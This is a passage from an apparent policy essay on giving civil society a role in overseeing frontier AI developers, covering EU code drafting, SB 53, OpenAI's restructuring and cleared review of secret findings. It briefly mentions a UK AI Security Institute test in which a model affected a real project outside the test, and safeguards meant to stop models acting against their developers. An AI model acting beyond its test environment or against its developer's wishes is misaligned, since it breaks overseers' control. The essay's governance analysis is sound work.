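The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the code describes one way to meet them. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, and prove its compliance another way. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code. The people who shaped the code therefore shaped much of what the law now means for signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

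The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants could comment on each draft, in working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts because the code was mainly addressed to them, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). In the same document, the Commission promised the other participants high-level minutes of these workshops.

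Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes how the two kinds of meeting differed. Developers could discuss the text with the experts directly. In the large meetings, other participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. Nobody could unmute themselves or type a comment. Insiders said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

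Civil society organisations made up 11% of the participants and industry nearly half, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025). Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since few companies build such models, but being one of 1,000 participants gives an organisation much less influence than an hour with the person writing the text.

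That access may have affected how the drafts treated discrimination. The second draft included large-scale, illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to make it optional, and the third draft did so. This does not prove that lobbying caused the change, since defenders of the third draft also made the legal argument that the Act's "systemic" risks are only those that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities.

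Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. A better defence is that the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, and that a code no developer signed would have achieved little. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) praises the process as transparent and inclusive, but acknowledges complaints that it moved too fast and required too much technical knowledge.

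Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also took a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported their claim that the consultancies helping the Commission had conflicts of interest. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the process. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised participants' comments. The consultants did not write the code, but their summaries could affect which comments the experts noticed.

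### What the final code conceded

5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter about the third draft, objected that developers could now choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and the risk of child sexual abuse material. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and The Future Society. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act sent the Commission a similar protest.

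The final code, published in July 2025, removed the optional category and directed developers to consider fundamental rights when they identify risks. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch group that took part in the drafting, welcomes this change. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, calls the final version more balanced than earlier drafts. Legislators wanted the same thing, so it is unclear how much the groups would have won without them.

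Other concessions came with exceptions. Developers must have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless they declare a model "similarly safe" to one already on the market or can't find a suitable evaluator. They also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which ALLAI strongly opposes.

The last stage of drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place in private, whereas people refused a seat in an American negotiated rulemaking can at least watch. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that several members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency without consulting Parliament, while most developers had reportedly received the full final draft. A few days earlier, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*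 (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) had also accused the Commission of giving leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. Industry was not satisfied either, and one trade association still called the code overly prescriptive.

### A forum that can only advise

The AI Act also provides for a permanent Advisory Forum, in which civil society, academics and companies advise the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. On June 1, 2026, the Commission announced the forum's 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants. Only 36 represent organisations registered as non-profit, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), a guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but academics also count as non-commercial, so the low share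 of non-profits does not by itself break the rule.

Applications had closed nine months earlier. While the groups waited, the Commission worked on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk AI, and legislators amended the Act. In April 2026, thirty organisations signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, which argued that without the forum, influencing these decisions required established contacts and a presence in Brussels, which many small groups lack.

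The forum's powers are modest. The Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, must meet at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. The Commission must also consult the forum before requesting technical standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the committee developing those standards draws its members largely from industry and that few civil society groups have the resources to join, so this consultation could be useful.

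None of this gives the forum a seat in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense. It has no right to attend the Commission's negotiations with a developer over a particular model, or to read that developer's confidential reports. Even the FDA's advisory committees, which cannot bind the agency, vote in public on individual drugs. Companies that signed the code have their own Signatory Taskforce, which has met at least four times, according to the European Commission.

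Developers could also give outsiders a say in their decisions. The code's text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It requires each signatory to describe whether input from outsiders influences its decisions to develop or release a model and, if so, by what process, but a signatory can comply by stating that such input has no influence.

### What outsiders can read

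Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks before releasing the model. The public receives at most a summary, which the developer has to publish only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an existing one.

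Reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The code does not require anyone to publish these reports, so a civil society group might never learn that an incident occurred.

California requires developers to publish more than Europe does. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their frameworks and risk summaries. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. Incident reports go only to the authorities, as in Europe.

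Civil society groups can start a dispute using only published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report for a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's ability to assist cyberattacks as "high". The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

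OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it believed this model could not. An outsider could check whether the wording was ambiguous by reading the framework, but checking whether the model could work autonomously for long periods would have required OpenAI's internal test results and the expertise to judge them.

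### Who can complain and who can sue

The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The law does not require the office to give complainants a decision or reasons, so the group could not easily tell whether officials had rejected its argument, were still considering it or had never read it. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only if they learn of it.

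An earlier complaint relied on consumer protection law. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt further releases of its GPT models. The commission had opened an investigation by July, though perhaps not because of the complaint, and OpenAI continued to release new models.

The EU has a formal complaints system, but most civil society groups cannot use it to complain about breaches of the rules that matter most for frontier AI. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about certain AI systems, such as those built into the largest online platforms. The tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce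 serious risks.

According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), only "downstream providers", which build AI systems on someone else's model, can use the channel for those duties. They know the model well but depend on its developer. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that they must give their names and that the developer can gain access to the file. A start-up whose only product runs on that developer's model therefore has good reason not to complain.

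A charity might gain standing to complain about a developer by offering the public its own advice chatbot, built on a commercial model, and so qualifying as a downstream provider. American environmentalists have similarly bought plane tickets to establish standing. The Future of Life Institute suggests complaining instead to a national market surveillance authority, which anyone can do. The authority must take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers. It is still unsettled whether such a complaint can concern a developer's duties.

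Experts have more leverage than campaigners. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if a majority of its members suspect that a model poses a serious risk, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A group with good evidence might do better to persuade the panel than to petition the Commission.

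European consumer organisations may be able to go to court. According to the European Commission's *Article 110*, the EU has added the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce under its Representative Actions Directive. These organisations can ask a judge to stop an illegal practice without proving that any consumer lost money. They usually need the consumers' agreement to obtain compensation.

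This is the closest any current AI law comes to Ayres and Braithwaite's third power, but the directive covers only violations that harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. It would probably cover a chatbot that manipulates its users. It is much less certain that a judge would apply it to a developer that skipped a test for biological weapons risks or neglected the security of a model it had never sold.

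### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

The most successful civil society campaign against a frontier developer so far did not use AI law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under its control. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. The new company would run the business, and the charity would give up control in exchange for shares.

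State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue if one gives away its assets or abandons its purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Outside groups generally can't bring such a case, although California's attorney general can authorise someone else to do so. The groups therefore tried to persuade Jennings and Bonta.

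In January 2024 Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. In April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked him to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and protect the charity's assets, which many of them wanted transferred to an independent charity. That month another open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the charity in control of the business. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. These demands partly conflicted, because the charity would have to give up control of the business to sell that control for the highest price.

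In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The details took until October. OpenAI then completed the restructuring on terms it had agreed with Bonta and Jennings:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' profits.
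- The foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, or stop its release.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

The OpenAI committee's power to stop a release goes further than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the committee belongs to the foundation, and when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The groups that wanted an independent charity did not get one. The foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. The groups were also not part of the final negotiations, and if OpenAI breaks the agreement, they will again have to persuade an attorney general to act.

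It is hard to say how much the campaign achieved. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was also suing the company over the restructuring, and the attorneys general might have insisted on similar terms without any petitions. Still, Public Citizen raised the issue almost a year before OpenAI published its plan, and OpenAI cited the views of civic leaders as a reason for changing course. Most likely, the groups made it politically risky for the two attorneys general, who had strong legal powers, to do nothing.

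The campaign would be difficult to repeat elsewhere because it relied on charity law, and no charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic. If one of them abandoned a safety promise, an attorney general would have no charitable assets to protect.

### Subpoenas to the critics

The campaign also showed that groups opposing a developer can be drawn into its legal disputes. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, during its lawsuit with Musk, had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53.

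Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for a record of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He said insurers later refused to cover the group.

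OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. A company is entitled to ask whether its opponent in court is secretly funding a campaign against it. That could justify asking about donations, but it is a weak reason to demand a group's conversations with legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good.

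In Ayres and Braithwaite's game, a firm neutralises a group by winning it over, but a firm could also make the group's work too expensive. A developer can pay lawyers for years to demand documents, while a group with three employees may have to stop its other work to search its emails for them. Any law that gave groups a right to sue developers would therefore need to limit these demands or help groups pay to answer them.

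### Powers held and missing

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Advisory Forum gives general advice; no seat in talks with a developer | None | Public comment on new rules; no seat in talks with a developer |
| Information | Summaries of frameworks and risk reports, with exceptions; no incident reports | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments; anonymised annual report on incidents from 2027 | Similar to California, with the annual report from 2028 |
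| Right to complain about a developer's safety duties | Downstream providers only; a route through national authorities is untested | Anyone can write to the attorney general, who need not respond | Anyone can write to the attorney general, who need not respond |
| Right to sue | Approved consumer organisations, if consumers' collective interests are at stake; untested for safety duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

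It would be hard to learn what effect a missing power would have by comparing these jurisdictions, because the same few companies operate in all of them. A developer that improves its testing to satisfy EU regulators will probably use the same tests in California. Comparing developers' conduct before and after a new law would not answer the question either, because models, competition and public attention all change quickly.

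A regulator could instead compare different duties within one law. Suppose the EU opened its complaints channel to nonprofits for half of the duties in the code, chosen at random. Nonprofits might be able to complain about late incident reports, for example, but not about missing outside evaluations. The AI Office would check every developer's compliance with all the duties before the change and again two years later. The experts who wrote the safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. With ten companies and ten duties, the regulator would have 100 cases to compare.

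If compliance improved more on the duties that groups could complain about, the right to complain would probably be the reason. If compliance improved on those duties but worsened on the others, groups would merely be diverting attention, as unions may have done with safety inspectors. If complaints rose but conduct didn't change, the new right would have mostly added work. With so few companies, the result would be rough, and it would understate the benefit if a developer responded to complaints by becoming more careful about everything. The EU could then test whether a right to sue adds anything to a right to complain by letting groups go to court over half of the duties they could already complain about.

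## Whether outsiders can be trusted with secret and urgent matters

Under tripartism, the third party and all its members can see all the information the regulator has. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted access this wide because rivals need to see regulators' deals to expose a representative who has grown too friendly with the firm.

Sharing a factory's safety reports rarely endangers anyone, because a criminal can't use a report that a saw has no guard. A frontier developer's file might describe training methods that a competitor would pay heavily for, or defences around its model weights, which would help a thief steal them. The results of testing whether a model can help make biological weapons might include part of a recipe. A group that shared such a file with 100,000 members would in effect be publishing it.

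Some decisions also can't wait for a meeting. A group whose board meets monthly would be too slow for California's 24-hour incident reports, or for the two weeks in which the EU's AI Office must respond to an alert from its scientific panel. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to have a single group take part, partly because this would cause the least delay where "no decision is the worst possible decision".

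### The dispute over unpublished cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in some of that mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the American code-breaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), that they were progressing much faster than expected. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

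The NSA reportedly asked the companies to stop. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that, according to the New York Times, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused. They also said the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on December 8 the NSA disputed that it had asked for a pause.

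The government warned the public on December 2. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the warning referred to weaknesses their researchers had found separately. The companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

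The best reason for telling only a few people is that nobody can repair this kind of flaw quickly. Every bank and government office that relies on the weakened mathematics has to replace its encryption, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027. A leaked method could help attackers in the meantime, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Anyone who knew in October could also have profited by selling Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography and fell sharply after the warning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

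The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, and that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) adds that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. A Reuters source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a long pause would erase the lead that makes secrecy useful.

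The two sides disagree mostly about who may do the research. They are closer on who may know the results, since Goldwasser does not ask the companies to publish an attack before anyone can defend against it. To answer the case for secrecy, supporters of tripartism therefore need to show only that a few outsiders could safely be told the results.

The group that knew the secret was already fairly large, with people at three companies and at least two government bodies. They kept it for months, and the leaks that followed revealed the pause and the proposed rules but not the mathematics. This suggests people can keep a dangerous method secret even when the decisions about it become known.

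A third party is supposed to check those decisions. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of how officials handled the encryption problem, and they may have been right about the models too, but outsiders can't tell whether officials treated all the companies alike. Even the public warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that one notice on December 2 found no immediate and widespread threat, while another, signed by the NSA alone, described "a significant threat". Both could be true, but a hospital deciding how fast to replace its encryption would have wanted clearer guidance.

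### Cryptographers who saw the findings early

Anthropic handled another set of findings more openly. On November 16 it sent its results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers, to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 members advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break. Two weeks later Anthropic published the results, and CIRG published its own assessment the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the current US standards, so organisations should keep moving to those standards.

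Qualified outsiders can therefore judge a difficult finding within two weeks. Secrecy held less well. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that *Nature* was already speculating about a breakthrough on November 26, and that announcing the review group added to the rumours. The rumours did little lasting harm because the findings threatened no system in use, but a practical break would have been a much harder test.

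The group is also not a public interest group in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense. Its members serve in a personal capacity, as CIRG notes on its website, and answer to no wider membership. A rule requiring American clearances could break up the group, since several members work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

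### Protective orders and local committees

California has long let outsiders see confidential data about the electricity market. A power producer that knew the most a utility would pay could charge that much, and households would bear the cost. State law therefore keeps such data from companies that trade in the market, but lets non-trading consumer groups see it under confidentiality rules.

Even an energy trading company can have a "reviewing representative" see confidential data when it intervenes in a case before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The representative must be an outside lawyer, consultant or expert who neither trades energy nor advises people who do. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can use the data only in the commission's formal proceedings. A protective order, a legally binding ban on disclosure, forbids them from passing the data to anyone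 in the market. Power producers wanted their own employees to qualify if they had no part in trading. San Diego Gas & Electric objected that this would cause endless disputes about who did what, and the commission admitted only outsiders. If a regulator can trust a lawyer hired by a power seller on these terms, it could probably trust one hired by a charity.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts access to details of how plants defend themselves against attack. Outsiders who challenge a licence can see some of these details if they need them for the case, pass a background check that includes fingerprinting, and accept a protective order. In 2004 the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League used this route to contest security at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, with the physicist Edwin Lyman as its expert.

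France has a local information commission near each nuclear site, made up of politicians, environmental groups, unions and experts. The commissions can question the operator and commission their own studies. They may tell the public what they learn, but the operator can withhold security and trade secrets from them.

| | Who sees what | Penalty for disclosure | What the group's members may hear |
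|---|---|---|---|
| California electricity cases | Approved representatives see market-sensitive data | The commission can punish a breach of its order as contempt | The representative's position, but not the confidential figures |
| US nuclear licensing cases | Vetted lawyers and experts see the security details they need | Fines or criminal prosecution | The public part of the case |
| French local commissions | All members see safety information, but not protected secrets | No special penalty, since the information is for the public | Almost everything the commission knows |

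The two American arrangements depend on a formal case in which an official can issue a protective order and decide what each side needs to see. A group worried about a frontier model has no such case to join. SB 53, for example, provides no hearing where the group could ask for a developer's confidential test results. Legislators would have to create both the proceeding and the right to see confidential material.

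### When only insiders know

A cleared representative can examine only the files that a developer or regulator has opened. In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, affected a real software project outside the test. The public received detailed accounts in October, when the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic, which had built the model being tested, published its own assessment. The institute said no harm had resulted, but a group that wanted to check this would have had to start about three months late and rely mainly on what those two organisations had chosen to publish.

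Whistleblowers can sometimes close this gap, because they already know the secret and need no clearance. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or a civil society group, so a report may go no further if the regulator doesn't want to act.

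The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, is broader. It protects contractors and former employees as well as staff, and lets them go public if the authorities have not acted in time, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. But it does not override national rules on classified information. If a government classified a cryptographic finding, an employee who revealed it to a campaign group could be prosecuted even if they had a good reason.

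### A cleared member during a 90-day wait

In November 2026, as part of a wider plan for legislation, Dario Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The usual legal tools would be too slow to use during that wait. A group that had to give 60 days' notice before suing, as under the Clean Water Act, could reach court only as a 60-day wait ended. A European whistleblower who waited three months for an answer would get it too late even if developers waited 90 days.

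A better design would bring outsiders in from the start. Suppose the law reserved places for three civil society members, each from a different organisation. The government would have to clear them in advance, since vetting can take longer than the wait itself. The review could then work as follows:

1. On the first day, the members read the developer's risk assessment and the government's test plan in a secure room. They can't take copies away.
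2. Over the next three weeks, they question the developer's staff and the evaluators, and can ask for a test to be repeated. If the model has found a way to attack encryption, they learn what it achieved and how the evaluators confirmed this, but not the method.
3. They attend the meetings at which the regulator and the developer agree on safety conditions. By day 40 they can file a written objection, which the regulator must answer within a week.
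4. The regulator decides by day 60. If a member believes it has overlooked a breach of a specific legal duty, that member can ask a cleared judge to extend the wait, but not beyond day 90.
5. The developer can then use the model unless the regulator or the judge has found a legal ground to stop it.

The members could not block the model themselves, publish the file, discuss it with their organisations' boards or trade on what they learned. A deliberate leak would be a crime, as it can be in nuclear cases. They could tell their organisations' members whether they had objected, which legal duty the objection concerned, and whether the regulator had answered it.

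The government would still control who had a clearance. If officials could withdraw it from a member who objected too often, the regulator would be choosing who oversees it. A judge should therefore have to approve any withdrawal, based on evidence that the member had broken the rules.

### A representative who cannot explain

Suppose a representative drops an objection because the developer promises better monitoring. The representative's organisation hears only that there was no objection. It can't tell whether the promise was good or whether the representative was tired, flattered or hoping for a job. Nobody can stand against the representative over a decision they aren't allowed to read about, so the contestability that Ayres and Braithwaite rely on largely disappears.

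Secrecy also makes capture easier, because a firm needs to win over only the groups that can see the file. In Ayres and Braithwaite's game, three groups were just enough to deter a firm that gained 2 by cheating. If one of the three cleared groups cost only 0.1 to win over instead of 0.5, the cost of capturing everyone would fall from 2 to 1.6, and the firm would again profit from cheating.

More members would make capture harder, but each of them might also leak secrets. The added risk should be small when people at several companies and agencies already know the secret. It would be larger if the outsiders' computers were poorly protected. A campaigner may also be more tempted than an engineer to publicise a danger.

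Secrecy could also end after a fixed period. The regulator could publish the record after a year unless a judge found that part of it was still dangerous. This would work well for the terms of a bargain, which seldom help an attacker, but less well for a flaw in encryption, which some organisations may take many years to fix. The law should therefore treat the two separately, so that protecting a dangerous method does not keep the whole negotiation secret.

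A trial could measure how well members can hold their representatives to account for secret work. A regulator could include security-cleared representatives of civil society organisations in half of its next 20 model reviews, chosen at random. It could give every participant, including officials and company staff, a slightly different copy of the file to trace any leak. Ten reviews without a leak would prove little, because leaks are rare. It would be more useful to have a random sample of each organisation's ordinary members read the full record a year later and say whether they would have made the same choices. If they mostly agreed with their representative, members would have some reason to trust a representative who could not explain those choices at the time. If they often found that the representative had given way without good reason, the organisation would do better to give up the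 seat and campaign on what it could say in public.

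## Who would hold the third seat

Factory workers can elect one of their own to represent them in safety talks. Nobody has as clear a claim to represent the people frontier AI might harm, because they include almost everyone and most know little about how developers work. The main candidates have different strengths.

| Candidate | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
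| AI safety organisations | How advanced models could fail or help criminals | Boards and donors | A few wealthy philanthropists |
| Consumer and rights groups | The law, and harm to users | Boards and, in some groups, members | Members, foundations and some governments |
| Unions | How AI changes work | Members, who elect the leaders | Members |
| Developers' employees | The models and the company's decisions | Their employer, or colleagues if they have a union | Their employer |
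| Citizens' assemblies | Little, until experts brief them | Nobody, once they disband | Whoever convenes them |
| Outside evaluators | Test results | Clients or a board | Developers, governments or philanthropists |

The candidates who know most about the models tend to be accountable to the fewest people outside the industry. This is a reason to prefer organisations with members, because expertise is easier to acquire than accountability. Within months, a union could hire people to examine test results, but a safety organisation with 20 staff could not quickly recruit a million members able to vote out its leaders.

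Unions may not want the seat, though. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that many American unions see reasons to back the industry, despite predictions that AI will destroy jobs. Construction unions, for example, want the work of building data centres. A union that took the seat might also use it to bargain over jobs, even when the law under discussion concerned biological weapons.

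### Employees of the developers

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about the risk that AI will soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that research, but did not ask for a pause. The letter shows that concern about speed is common inside the companies. It does not show that staff would oppose their managers, because the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

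Employees have reasons not to support a delay. Many own shares in their company and could lose money. Some also believe that their company should win. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said that staff there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

Contracts can discourage criticism too. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) describes a letter in which 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, objected to confidentiality agreements. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's contract for researchers barred them for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, after former researcher Sofia Liguori made it public.

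A union could protect employees who speak up, and DeepMind's London staff are trying to form one. In spring 2026, the staff who had joined the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google declined but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not satisfy the staff, and in November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that roughly 1,000 staff are eligible. Google's spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

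Even a successful ballot might give the union little say over safety. The organisers want employees to be able to refuse projects, especially military ones, on ethical grounds. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that in May Google declined to bargain on a similar list, "pay, hours and holiday".

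The researchers would still have informal power because they are hard to replace. If 50 of them refused to work on a model until the company repeated a safety test, managers might give in faster than they would to a lawsuit. But the same researchers might not object to a risk that fell mostly on other people if taking it made their own shares more valuable. Employees would be most useful as protected sources of information for a group that doesn't depend on the company.

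### Evaluators and citizens' assemblies

Outside evaluators already see models before the public does, but mostly on terms that developers set. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5, a condition it said it had not accepted for its other published reports. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

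The permanent access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would help if the companies could not withdraw it from critics. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the two companies and Google are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release. Developers will fund the authority, so evaluators who relied on it for work would still depend on the companies they test.

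Evaluators also have an interest in more testing. *Tripartism* notes that vendors of safety equipment have pushed for tougher American product standards, and a company that sells evaluations might do the same. This interest would make the company a useful ally for a cautious group, but a poor judge of whether another month of tests is worth the delay.

Citizens' assemblies have no such interest. Organisers choose members by lot, often adjusting for age, sex and region, then give them time to question experts. In early 2024 Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends to discuss AI policy. An assembly like this can weigh broad choices, such as how much delay to accept for more safety. It can't follow a developer's testing for two years or bring a lawsuit after its members have gone home, but it could choose an organisation to do so.

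### From a moratorium to children's safety

On September 29, 2026, a coalition called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives a rough count of the supporters, who work on subjects from labour rights to racial justice. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the text. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions:

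- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and the models have effective shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and what they spend on safety.
- Companies must prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and executives can face criminal liability.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control.
- Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

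Other coalitions have different priorities. Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* states the position of more than 200 organisations and individuals who want to keep AI out of military decisions to kill. In July 2026, more than 50 organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to protect children, according to Save the Children. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes two networks from poorer countries that object mainly to the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies.

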